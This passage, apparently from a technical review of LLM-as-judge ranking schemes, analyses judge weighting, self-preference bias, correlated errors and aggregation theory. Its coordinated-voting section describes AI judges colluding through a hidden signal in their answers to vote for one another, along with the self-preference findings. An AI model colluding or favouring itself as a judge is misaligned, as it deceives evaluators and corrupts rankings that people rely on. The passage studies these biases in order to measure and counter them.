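The researchers then tested, question by question, whether a judge is more likely to mark an answer correctly when it can answer the question itself. Most judges called too many answers correct, so the researchers controlled for whether the marked answer was correct. The remaining correlation between answering and judging correctly was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases and never above 0.5. Lin and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are largely independent.

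That objection to Peer Rank goes too far, because Peer Rank gives each judge one weight for all questions and so depends on whether models that answer better overall also judge better overall. The figures are also low partly because of arithmetic. If a judge answers 70% of questions correctly and marks 90% correctly, the plain correlation between the two can't exceed about 0.51, even if every marking mistake falls on a question the judge couldn't answer. But the result weakens the theory that judges solve each question before marking it.

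When Lin and colleagues showed each judge its own answer as a reference, the correlations rose by about 0.35 on average. This made judging depend more on answering, as Peer Rank assumes. But on MMLU Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, seeing their own answers helped only judges that answered more than half of the questions correctly.

### Open-ended questions

Most pairwise rankings are for tasks without a right answer. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) ranked 15 models by how often GPT-4o preferred their answers to a baseline's, and again by how well their own verdicts agreed with GPT-4o's. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.971 on Arena-Hard, a set of mostly technical requests, and 0.839 on the AlpacaEval instructions.

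Both figures depend on a filter that dropped every pair on which GPT-4o changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. The filter removed more than half of the pairs, and without it the correlations fell to 0.793 and 0.743. They also fell when a weaker model supplied the reference verdicts. A model that resembles GPT-4o will tend to write answers that GPT-4o picks and to reach the same verdicts, so some of the correlation may come from that resemblance.

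In the same study, Liu and colleagues measured 23 models' agreement with human preferences in the HelpSteer3 data set, using only pairs with a clear preference. The Spearman correlation between the models' agreement and their places on Chatbot Arena was 0.813. This is some of the best evidence for the weak form, because both rankings are based on human preferences rather than a model's.

A judge's habits can predict its rating even without a standard. Ramaswamy, Demeure and Rrapaj (2025), in *Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores*, a paper from the conference EMNLP, had 24 models judge 2,800 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. The pairs came from 140 match-ups between models, with at least 20 questions each. If a judge prefers the first model of a match-up on a share p of the questions, its consistency on that match-up is

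1 − 4 × p × (1 − p)

A judge's score for a match-up is 0 if it prefers each model equally often and 1 if it always prefers the same one. Its final score is the average over all match-ups. Final scores ranged from 0.093 for Vicuna-13B to 0.257 for Llama 3.1 405B, which is roughly what a judge would get by picking the same model in each match-up 65% and 75% of the time, respectively.

These scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.91 with the judges' own Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena. Ranking the models by consistency placed them an average of 2.8 places from their Elo positions. Using only the ten match-ups with the largest gaps in strength still gave a correlation of 0.88, since good judges recognise a large gap reliably and poor ones don't.

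This consistency is closer to the discrimination parameter than to giving the same verdict on repeat runs, which is weak evidence of accuracy, because a judge that responds sharply to quality also produces lopsided match-ups. The finding suggests that Peer Rank's weights and estimated reliability would often favour the same judges on a panel of mixed strength. It doesn't show that the consistent judges were right. Ramaswamy and colleagues had human votes for the same pairs but didn't use them, and a judge that always prefers the longer answer would also look consistent whenever one model writes more than the other.

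### Among the strongest models

Both correlations are largely due to the difference between strong and weak models. Ramaswamy and colleagues found a correlation of 0.74 within their weakest group of judges, 0.76 within the middle group and 0.12 within the strongest, which consists of the ten models rated from 1206 to 1315.

The HelpSteer3 figures show the same pattern. In Liu and colleagues' table, the correlation between judging and Chatbot Arena position is 0.75 among the twelve lowest-placed models and 0.17 among the top eleven. Of those eleven, Qwen2.5-72B was tenth on Chatbot Arena but third as a judge, while Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite was second there and ninth as a judge. With so few models, the true correlation could easily be moderate, but a figure of 0.17 gives no support to weighting a panel of top models by their Arena ratings.

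Newer models tend to be better judges, but there are large exceptions. On JudgeBench, the three best of the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all released in February 2026. But GPT-5.4, released a month later, got 81.2% of the pairs right, less than the much cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 (83.1%) and GPT-oss 120B (85.4%). On MT-Bench, GPT-5.4-mini agreed with people less than any other judge did, including GPT-4o-mini from 2024.

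Weights based on candidate scores also have a practical problem, because a model may get its score with reasoning switched on and then judge with it switched off to save money.

A judge's rank also depends on the benchmark. DeepSeek V3.2 ranked third on MT-Bench and 13th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 ranked 17th and fifth, so a single ranking of the models as candidates can't match both rankings of them as judges. Some of this movement is due to small differences between judges on MT-Bench, where Cohen's kappa ranged only from 0.376 to 0.511 across all 21 judges, compared with 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench.

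In *RankJudge*, a judge must pick the better of two conversations, find the turn that contains the flaw and name the type of flaw. The ratings of its 21 judges span nearly 1,200 Elo points, and several open models rank above proprietary frontier models, so a frontier model isn't necessarily one of the best judges. These ratings depend on the task, since a judge that picks the right conversation but names the wrong type of flaw gets no credit.

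*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) found a case where stronger models may be worse judges. It tested how well seven judges noticed that an answer left something out. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest in general ability, came last, and GPT-4o-mini, the weakest, tied for first. The rank correlation between general ability and spotting omissions was −0.27, but seven judges are far too few to distinguish this from zero, and their scores were only about ten points apart. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also written the flawed answers, but the same pattern appeared when another model wrote them.

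The strongest models may differ little as judges, at least on easy judging tasks. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol marked 1,540 puzzle answers, and each pair of judges agreed on between 95.3% and 96.9% of them. If the judges marked each answer either right or wrong, all three agreed on about 94% of the answers, and no weighting could change those results. On the rest, weights would overturn the majority only if one judge had more than half the total weight. However, these judges had a reference answer to check against, which made their job much easier than judging open-ended answers.

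### Kindness and plain speech

Chang and colleagues say that their premise probably depends on the constitution. They write that kind models are probably better at judging kindness, but that plainspoken models may not be better at judging plainspokenness.

The difference probably lies in what each trait requires. A model has to notice what a person needs, both to answer kindly and to tell real concern from flattery. Plain speech is more a habit of style. A model that writes ornate prose can still recognise a short, direct sentence, so a panel's judging skill may be unrelated to how plainly its members write. The GPQA science questions are the easiest case for EigenBench, because judging an answer takes the same knowledge as giving one.

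EigenBench's test of how loving six small models were shows that a model's judge weight can change a lot without any obvious change in its judging skill. By trust score, plain Llama 3.1 8B had 11% of the judge weight, while a copy with the loving constitution in its prompt had 26%. EigenBench shows the constitution to every judge, so the prompted copy had little extra information about the criteria. The prompt may have made it judge more carefully, but its higher weight comes from its more loving answers.

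A model can also be better at judging than at answering. Liu and colleagues point out that training a model specifically as a judge could improve its verdicts without improving its answers. Peer Rank would give such a model a low weight.

### How strong the correlation has to be

The obvious defence of these schemes is that they need only the weak form, and most of the evidence supports it for panels of mixed strength. Suppose someone picks a verdict at random, choosing each judge with a probability equal to its weight. The chance that the verdict is right is

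average accuracy of the judges + r × V × s

Here r is the correlation between the judges' weights and their accuracies, s is the standard deviation of the accuracies, and V is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. Weighting raises the result whenever r is positive. V was about 1 for Peer Rank's five judges and about 0.1 for EigenBench's GPQA panel. With r = 0.3 and s = 5 points, weighting would add 1.5 points for Peer Rank and 0.15 points for EigenBench.

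Unequal weights also make a panel worse at averaging out its judges' mistakes. If the judges are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, N weighted judges average out noise only as well as N/(1 + V²) equally weighted ones, where V is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. Peer Rank's five judges are equivalent to about two and a half equally weighted ones, while EigenBench's fifteen are equivalent to almost fifteen. A weak correlation between answering well and judging well can therefore justify mild weights but not extreme ones.

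The next table applies Peer Rank's actual weights to single verdicts from five judges whose mistakes are independent. One judge has zero weight, and the top judge's verdict wins unless the other three all disagree with it.

| Accuracy of the two judges with most weight | Accuracy of the other three | Equal weighting | Peer Rank's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 81.5% | 83.2% |
| 70% | 60% | 75.0% | 74.2% |
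| 65% | 65% | 76.5% | 71.8% |
| 60% | 70% | 78.1% | 69.6% |

The weights correlate with accuracy at about 0.97 in both of the first two rows, but they help only when the gap between the judges is large. When weight and accuracy are unrelated, the weights lower the result by almost five points, and when they are negatively correlated, by more than eight. The three judges that Li and colleagues tested on the Vicuna questions were only 3.6 points apart.

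Real judges share many mistakes, so adding judges helps less than in this calculation, and concentrating the weight on a few judges does less harm. A ranking also averages over thousands of verdicts, which removes much of the random error whatever the weights, but doesn't remove a consistent bias in the judges with the most weight.

The weights can't show whether the assumption that better answerers are better judges has failed. Peer Rank and EigenBench calculate them from candidate results alone, so the weights are just as unequal when those results have zero or negative correlation with judging skill. If the top candidates are poor judges, their verdicts help set the scores that determine the next round of weights.

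A small sample of human verdicts can reveal that a highly weighted judge is barely better than guessing. With 200 labelled comparisons and judges that are right about 62% of the time, each judge's measured accuracy has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points. That is precise enough to identify such a judge, but not to rank GPT-4, Claude-1 and GPT-3.5 as judges on the Vicuna questions.

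## Self-preference, shared errors and coordinated voting

Some judges favour their own answers, some make the same mistakes as the rest of the panel, and some could coordinate their votes. Most weighting schemes compute judge weights from the same verdicts that rank the candidates, so a biased verdict can distort the weights as well as the scores.

### How a vote for oneself feeds back

In the three-judge example from Peer Rank, judge B gave itself a win rate of 0.70 and gave A 0.60. Suppose B favours itself more, giving itself 0.90 and A 0.40, while the other judges' verdicts stay the same. With the old weights (0.62 for A, 0.38 for B and 0 for C), B's win rate would rise from 0.54 to 0.62, still behind A's 0.71. But a higher win rate increases B's weight, so its votes for itself count for more and raise its win rate again. The weights settle at 0.47 for A and 0.53 for B, and B overtakes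 A with a win rate of 0.69 against 0.64.

Equal weighting would also put B first here, by 0.62 to 0.57. Feedback makes the effect larger with Peer Rank, where the change in B's votes adds 0.14 to B's win rate, compared with 0.07 with equal weighting. EigenTrust has a milder form of the same feedback. B's share of the trust rises from 0.37 to 0.44, while a plain average of the trust matrix would raise it to 0.41.

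Self-preference helps a model most when the model already has a high weight. If judge C, which ranks last, raised the win rate it gives itself from 0.60 to 0.80 and lowered those it gives A and B equally, Peer Rank's final scores wouldn't change, because C would still rank last and have no weight.

### Measuring self-preference

A model that votes for itself 80% of the time may simply write the best answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the score a judge gives its own answer with a trusted "gold" score for the same answer. Without gold scores, researchers can compare how different judges rate the same candidate.

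Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, used the comparison between judges to measure favour towards related models. Judges from four families of open models compared answers from the same four families on 194 requests, in both display orders, but no judge saw its own answers. The simplest measure, how much more support a judge gives its own family than the others, made Qwen look very biased (16 points) and Yi unbiased (−0.4 points). But Qwen's answers were also the best on the panel and Yi's the worst. Holding the candidate fixed gives a different picture:

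| Candidate family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

The average lift is 6.7 points. It didn't shrink when the researchers controlled for the verdicts of two human annotators on a subset of the answers, so a real difference in quality probably doesn't explain it. The human check is noisy, since the two annotators agreed on only two thirds of the pairs they labelled.

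A judge's weight determines how much of this lift reaches the ranking. A judge with a quarter of the total weight would add about 1.7 points to a related candidate's win rate. A judge with 49%, the share GPT-4 had under Peer Rank, would add 3.3 points.

In other studies, the sign of self-preference differs between models. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used the same kind of comparison and found that a Gemma judge favoured its family by 3.8 points and a Llama judge by 2.6, while a Qwen judge marked its own family down by 2.8. After controlling for quality, *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. In *UDA* (2025), self-preference on Arena-Hard ranged from −38% to +90% across judges. For judges of answers about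 images, *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports fairly strong self-preference in Gemini 2.5 Pro and low self-preference in GPT-4o.

There is no standard correction for self-preference, so anyone who wants to correct for it has to measure it on their own panel and task. This is especially true because most of these judges are much less capable than current models.

### Dropping self-votes, hiding names and using separate judges

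The obvious remedy is to drop a judge's votes in any comparison that includes the judge itself. The whole comparison has to be dropped because, in a pairwise ranking, a vote for oneself is also a vote against an opponent. If a scheme with equal weights ignored the 0.90 that judge B gave itself but kept the 0.40 that B gave A, B would still beat A by 0.475 to 0.40.

Dropping self-votes discards data. With N candidates, a judge's own answers appear in 2/N of all pairs, which is 40% for five models and 13% for fifteen. Li and colleagues also got worse results from Peer Rank without self-votes, because the other judges underrated GPT-4. And dropping self-votes doesn't stop a judge from favouring a related model or, as Margalit and colleagues point out, from improving its own rank by marking down its competitors.

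When judges give marks instead of comparing pairs, dropping self-votes can also favour harsh judges, because a harsh judge's low marks then count against every candidate except itself. In Margalit and colleagues' panel of twelve, the highest-scoring models tended to be the harshest markers, so leaving out a strong model's own marks gave it a slightly more generous panel. The effect was small, and adjusting for each judge's severity moved no model by more than two places.

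Hiding the models' names is easy, and EigenBench does it by default. Margalit and colleagues found that showing the names raised some models' scores and lowered others', so hiding them removes one influence on the scores. But a judge can favour familiar text without knowing which model wrote it. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to each judge. On average, a judge gave each token (a word or part of a word) about twice the probability when the answer came from a model in its own family. Accounting for predictability reduced judges' estimated preference for their own family by 61%, although that doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference.

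Hiding names may increase self-preference in large models. According to *UDA*, large models favoured their own answers less when the real names were visible, while small models favoured theirs more.

Using judges that aren't candidates breaks the feedback loop completely. It also removes the source of the weights in Peer Rank and EigenTrust, so they have to come from an exam or a reliability estimate instead. A bigger drawback is that a leaderboard usually includes the strongest models, and excluding them and their relatives as judges may leave only weaker ones. A compromise is to balance the model families on the panel. *OSCAR* instead keeps all the verdicts and uses an extended ranking model to estimate how much each judge favours its own family.

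Awuni and colleagues report that a panel with a judge related to one of the candidates reached a different outcome from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. Favouritism doesn't explain all of these differences, because removing one family from the balanced panel also changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes.

### The effective number of judges

Even a panel of complete outsiders can make the same mistakes. Suppose n judges make errors with the same variance v, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r. The error of their average then has variance

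v × (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

The average of m independent judges would have variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Nine judges with r = 0.5 count as 9/5, or 1.8, independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind cannot raise this number above 1/r, which is 2 here.

The formula requires the correlation between the judges' errors. In Margalit and colleagues' study, the judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.609, but this figure can't go into the formula because part of it comes from judges correctly recognising the same good answers.

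*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three of the tasks test reasoning about short texts, such as whether one sentence follows from another, and have 100 human labels per item. In another task, RewardBench, the models choose the better of two answers.

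| Task | Correlation of errors | Effective judges | Majority vote | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On every task, the nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones, and the panel never clearly beat its best member. Identifying that member requires human labels. Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it appears, since the judges were wrong on 9.1% of the MNLI items on which all nine agreed. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between them to 0.456.

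The last column probably sets too high a target. Kohli controlled for difficulty by grouping items by how much people disagreed about them. If an item is easy for people but hard for language models, the judges' shared errors on it would therefore count as a sign of dependence between them. The item may just be hard for all of them, although the result is the same for someone relying on the panel.

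Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on the three text tasks. Kohli drew the labels at random from the 100 available for each item, which removes any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes, so real human panels might do somewhat worse.

Shared errors also change what uneven weights cost. If the weights w add up to 1, the effective number becomes

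1 / (r + (1 − r) × sum of w²)

When judges' errors are independent, Peer Rank's weights reduce five judges to the equivalent of about two and a half. When the errors have a correlation of r = 0.4, five equally weighted judges are equivalent to only 1.9 independent ones, and Peer Rank's weights reduce that to 1.6. Because weighting loses less independence in this case, favoring the better judges becomes relatively more attractive.

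### Why mixing families doesn't solve it

Choosing judges from different companies does very little to make their errors independent. In Kohli's panel, two models from the same family had a correlation only 0.047 higher than two from different families, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.603. Keeping just the best judge from each family left seven judges, equivalent to 1.93 independent ones.

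Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why lower correlation may not help much. If two judges accept a false claim with probabilities p and q, both accept it with probability

p × q + r × √(p × (1 − p) × q × (1 − q))

Suppose two judges each accept 25% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both accept the same false claim in 13.0% of cases. If the correlation is 0.26, this falls to 11.1%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each judge's error rate from 25% to about 22% would have the same effect.

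Those two correlations are the averages that Gorbett and colleagues found among 15 open models, for pairs within a family and across families. They used a simple classifier to read each model's verdicts from its internal activations. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% within a family to 8.9% across families. With a second type of classifier, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, even though the correlation fell. A more accurate second judge from the same family can therefore be a better choice than a less accurate one from another family.

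Models that get a question wrong also tend to choose the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), they did so 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. A scheme that gives more weight to the strongest models may therefore also favor the judges whose mistakes overlap most.

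### A consistent majority can be wrong

None of the schemes that work without human labels can distinguish a shared bias from good judgement. Qian and colleagues state that if most judges are consistent and share a preference, such as for longer answers, that preference may survive in BT-sigma's ranking, and the verdicts alone can't show whether the majority or the minority is right.

Suppose two judges prefer candidate A to B 90% of the time, and three judges prefer B 80% of the time. With equal weighting, A wins 48% of the comparisons, so B ranks first. Now suppose a model fits a discrimination parameter for each judge, allowing only positive values. If A is better, the model fits the first two judges well and treats the other three as nearly random. If B is better, it does the reverse. The average log-probability per verdict is higher with A ranked first (−0.546) than with B ranked first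 (−0.578), so the model ranks A first and gives the two more consistent judges nearly all the influence.

This answer is right if the two judges are experts and the other three are careless, but wrong if the two judges just prefer long answers and A writes more. The verdicts and the fit are identical in both cases. If the three judges had also been 90% consistent, the result would have matched their preference instead, again without any evidence about who was right.

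Peer Rank and EigenTrust have a similar problem. If most judges favor long answers, candidates that write them get high scores and therefore high weights. If those candidates also favor long answers when they judge, their high weights strengthen the bias.

More verdicts from the same panel make a shared preference easier to detect, but determining whether that preference reflects quality requires evidence from outside the panel.

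### Ranking methods that allow for shared errors

A method that accounts for which judges tend to err together can at least avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose judge A is right 80% of the time, and judges B and C are right 75% of the time but always give the same verdict. The best weights for independent judges are ln 4 = 1.39 for A and ln 3 = 1.10 for each of the others, so B and C together outvote A by 2.20 to 1.39. But C adds no information to B's verdict, so the two should split B's weight, which would let A win because it is more accurate than B.

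Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, add a term for each pair of judges that tends to vote together. If the pattern of dependence is the same whichever label is correct, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that discount repeated evidence. If the pattern changes with the correct label, no set of judge weights is enough, and the rule must take into account which judges agree. They prove that methods assuming independence can then keep making mistakes however many judges there are. With six model judges on three real tasks, they report better results than the classical methods.

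Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) assume in *CARE* that a judge's scores reflect both the true quality of an answer and hidden influences, such as length, that affect several judges at once. Their method first separates direct links between particular judges from patterns across the whole panel. It then treats one of the panel-wide patterns as quality and scores each answer by it.

The method is weakest at choosing the right pattern. Its simpler version, CARE-SVD, picks the strongest pattern by default, assuming that quality influences the judges more than anything else they all respond to. If length is the strongest shared influence, CARE-SVD will rank the answers by length. The researchers suggest using a small set of human-rated answers when this assumption is in doubt.

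The method was tested with panels of 11 to 20 small models, each with up to 14 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy on five sets of preferences. Dawid-Skene, a standard method from 1979, estimates each judge's error rates but assumes that the judges make errors independently.

| Data | Majority vote | Average score | Dawid-Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 55.1% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
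| PKU, better answer | 70.1% | 72.6% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU, safer answer | 69.8% | 71.7% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 62.6% | 63.4% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summaries | 60.0% | 68.3% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

CARE-Tensor, the more elaborate version, beat both forms of equal weighting on all five sets, by 1.3 to 13.1 points over the average score. This is some of the better evidence that allowing for shared errors helps. But CARE-SVD did worse than a majority vote on three of the five, and someone without labels couldn't check which version was more accurate. Dawid-Skene, which estimates reliability but ignores dependence, fell to about 55% on both PKU sets, much worse than equal weighting. The table covers single verdicts, not rankings, and even 58% is a low accuracy on Chatbot Arena.

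In Kohli's tests, Dawid-Skene and weights based on accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. Weights designed to offset the correlations closed 20.6% of that gap on RewardBench but did worse than a majority vote on AlphaNLI. Reweighting can reduce double counting, but it can't produce a correct verdict when every judge is wrong.

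### Coordinated voting

Judges could also collude, even when names are hidden, by putting a secret signal in their answers and voting for any answer that contains it. Chang and colleagues tested this on EigenBench with one model playing several personas. They started with three ordinary personas and added up to five that were told to include the signal in their answers and favour it as judges.

The coordinated personas' scores rose quickly as their number grew. The scores of the three ordinary personas barely changed relative to one another, even when the coordinated group was in the majority. That makes sense, since a judge looking for the signal has no reason to distort a comparison between two answers that lack it. But the researchers kept the average score of the ordinary personas fixed, so the steady scores show only that these personas kept their order and spacing. Coordinated personas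 could still have overtaken them.

The personas also didn't always follow the instruction to favour their own group. Chang and colleagues expect that a more forceful prompt would let the group dominate the ranking once it had a majority.

EigenTrust can make such a group stronger than equal votes would. Suppose two of five models coordinate and give 90% of their approval to each other and themselves. The three honest judges give the pair 40%, its fair share. With equal weighting, the pair gets 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 60% of all approval. With EigenTrust, the pair's share g has to satisfy

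g = g × 0.9 + (1 − g) × 0.4

which gives g = 80%. The weights double the group's unfair gain, from 20 points to 40.

### What human and fixed judges add

Adding a judge whose weight doesn't depend on the candidates' scores limits this feedback. In the example, EigenBench's teleportation could make the walk use a person's approval with a probability of 30% at each step. If the person gives the pair its fair 40%, the pair's share falls from 80% to about 62%. With a probability of 50%, it falls to 53%. The pair still gains, but it can no longer take over. Even if it approved only of itself, which would earn it all the trust under plain EigenTrust, a 30% probability would limit its share to 69%.

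A fixed panel of trusted models would limit the feedback in the same way and cost less, as long as none of them responds to the group's signal. But it would do little to correct errors that most language models share. People can catch those errors better, since their own mistakes are less likely to match the models'.

Human verdicts are most useful on pairs that separate quality from a suspected bias. To test whether a panel rewards length, for example, people could compare short, correct answers with long, flawed ones. A random sample would contain fewer such pairs, and a strongly biased panel could still agree with people on most of the others. Each pair needs verdicts from several people, because individual human verdicts are also noisy.

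## How much weighting can gain over equal votes

If judges make independent mistakes and their accuracies are known, a simple formula gives the best possible weights. This ideal case shows how much weighting could gain before estimation errors and shared mistakes reduce the benefit. When the judges are similarly accurate, the gain can be exactly zero.

### The best weights for independent judges

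Suppose a panel has to pick the better of two answers, and either answer is equally likely to be the better one. Each judge is right with its own probability p. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, studied this problem for groups such as the department heads of a firm. The panel is right most often if it takes a weighted vote and gives each judge the weight

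w = ln(p / (1 − p))

PRE uses the same formula for the judges that pass its exam. The formula follows from Bayes' rule. A judge with 80% accuracy is four times as likely to vote for A when A is better as when B is better, so its vote for A multiplies the odds that A is better by four. Each independent vote multiplies the odds again, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum. The weighted vote therefore picks the answer that is more probable given the votes.

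The three judges from the Peer Rank study had accuracies of 64.3% (GPT-4), 62.1% (GPT-3.5) and 60.7% (Claude-1) on the Vicuna questions. Their best weights are 0.59, 0.49 and 0.43. The two smaller weights add up to more than 0.59, so GPT-4 can't outvote the other two, and any two judges who agree decide the result. The best weighted vote therefore gives the same results as a majority vote with equal weights.

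Peer Rank gave GPT-4 more weight than Claude-1 and GPT-3.5 combined, so in a panel of just these three, GPT-4 would decide every disagreement. If their mistakes were independent, this would lower the panel's accuracy from 68.2% with equal votes to 64.3%. GPT-4 would need an accuracy above 71.7% to justify overruling the other two.

With three judges and no ties, a weighted vote can only follow the majority or let one judge decide everything. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, show how a small change in one judge can switch the best rule from one to the other. The table includes three of their panels, and all the figures assume independent mistakes:

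| Judges' accuracies | Best judge alone | Equal votes | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64.3%, 62.1%, 60.7% | 64.3% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| 70%, 65%, 60% | 70.0% | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| 70%, 60%, 55% | 70.0% | 67.3% | 70.0% |
| 90%, 90%, 60%, 60%, 60% | 90.0% | 87.7% | 92.7% |
| 90%, 55%, 55%, 55%, 55% | 90.0% | 72.2% | 90.0% |

In the fourth panel, the two strong judges win whenever they agree, and when they disagree, a majority of the three weaker judges decides. Weights of 0.26 for each strong judge and 0.16 for each weak one produce the same decisions as weights of 0.47 and 0.02. Weights therefore don't have to be precise, as long as the same groups of judges win.

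The formula also gives a judge the same weight on every panel, so adding a very weak model doesn't change the other judges' weights. In Peer Rank, adding one can change them sharply.

### One strong judge among near-random ones

Weighting can improve the last panel in the table the most. The strong judge has a weight of 2.20 and the others 0.20 each, so the strong judge decides every verdict. Compared with equal votes, this changes 25.6% of the verdicts, 21.7% from wrong to right and 3.9% from right to wrong. An equal vote would need about 160 independent judges, each with 55% accuracy, to match the one strong judge.

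A ranking depends on many verdicts, so asking more questions can often make up for poor weights. With the last panel, equal weighting needs about five times as many questions as the best weights to identify the better of two candidates with the same confidence. With the three judges from the Peer Rank study, it needs only about 2% more. Both figures assume that each judge prefers the better candidate's answer as often as its accuracy suggests.

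All of this assumes independent mistakes. When mistakes are related, Shapley and Grofman give examples in which no weighted vote is the best rule.

### The cost of estimating the weights

In practice, someone has to estimate each judge's accuracy. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, analyse the case where each judge has first answered m questions with known answers and got k right. The obvious estimate of p is k/m, which gives a weight of ln(k / (m − k)). This weight is infinite for a judge that gets every test question right, even if there were only five.

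They compare this with two safer choices. One uses k/m − 1/2 as the weight, which works even with a single test question but can't take full advantage of one excellent judge. The other starts from a prior assumption about how accurate judges tend to be. If every accuracy from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the weight becomes

w = ln((k + 1) / (m − k + 1))

A judge with five right answers out of five now has a weight of 1.79, and one with three out of five has 0.29.

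Berend and Kontorovich simulated panels of five judges. In one experiment, they chose the accuracies for which a vote with weights of p − 1/2 falls furthest short of a vote with the best weights. The obvious formula overtook both k/m − 1/2 and the weights with a prior after about 13 test questions per judge. In another experiment, they drew the accuracies at random between 0 and 1. The obvious formula then needed about 60 questions to overtake k/m − 1/2, and the weights with a prior were better than both throughout. On average, half of these judges were worse than guessing, so the figure of 60 doesn't carry over directly to language models.

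When judges are similarly reliable, weighting can gain little, and noisy estimates of the weights can reduce accuracy. For the three judges from the Peer Rank study, equal votes are already optimal. Weights estimated from 50 labelled comparisons per judge would produce a rule different from majority vote nearly half the time, usually because one judge could outvote the other two. With 200 labelled comparisons per judge, this would still happen about 11% of the time. Letting one judge decide would lower accuracy by 4 to 7.5 percentage points, depending on the judge.

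Estimating accuracy without labels is also possible. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, call this correcting a true-false exam without an answer key. Suppose the majority of the other judges is right with probability P, and their mistakes are independent of this judge's. The share r of questions on which the judge agrees with that majority then satisfies

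r − 1/2 = (2P − 1) × (p − 1/2)

More accurate judges agree with the majority more often, but their agreement rates differ less than their accuracies do. If P is 70%, a judge with 64.3% accuracy agrees with the majority 55.7% of the time, and one with 60.7% accuracy agrees 54.3% of the time. The gap shrinks from 3.6 points to 1.4, so measuring it equally well takes about six times as many comparisons. That may be feasible, since unlabelled comparisons are easy to collect.

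Balasubramanian and colleagues simulated six independent judges and found that weights learned without labels beat equal votes when the judges differed in quality. Real judges share mistakes, though, and a judge that makes the same mistakes as the majority looks more accurate than it is.

### How well equal votes do

Decentralized Arena weights its judges, although Yin and colleagues describe it as democratic. Its highest reported correlation with Chatbot Arena, 0.974 across 66 models, therefore comes from weighted votes and isn't evidence for equal ones.

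Without weights, the panel's correlation on the MT-Bench questions was 0.949, only 0.008 lower than with them. The three single judges that Yin and colleagues report scored 0.815 (Llama 3 70B), 0.930 (Gemma 2 27B) and 0.938 (Qwen2 70B). Most of the panel's advantage over these judges therefore came from using many judges rather than from weighting them.

*Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2024) gave every model an equal vote. Twenty models wrote advice on 100 conflicts between people, such as one over a brother who is being bullied and wants it kept secret. Every model then compared each model's advice with advice from one fixed model, Qwen1.5-32B, with each pair shown in both orders. For the human ranking, 102 people compared advice from nine of the models.

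The table gives the Spearman correlation between the council's rankings and the human one. It also includes Margalit and colleagues' equally weighted panel, whose judges gave marks instead of comparing pairs:

| Judges | Reference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Council of 20 | Human ranking of nine models | 0.92 |
| Council's four top models | Human ranking of nine models | 0.88 |
| Council's smallest models | Human ranking of nine models | 0.88 |
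| 11 peers per answer | Accuracy of 12 models on TruthfulQA | 0.88 |
| 11 peers per answer | Accuracy of 12 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems | 0.76 |

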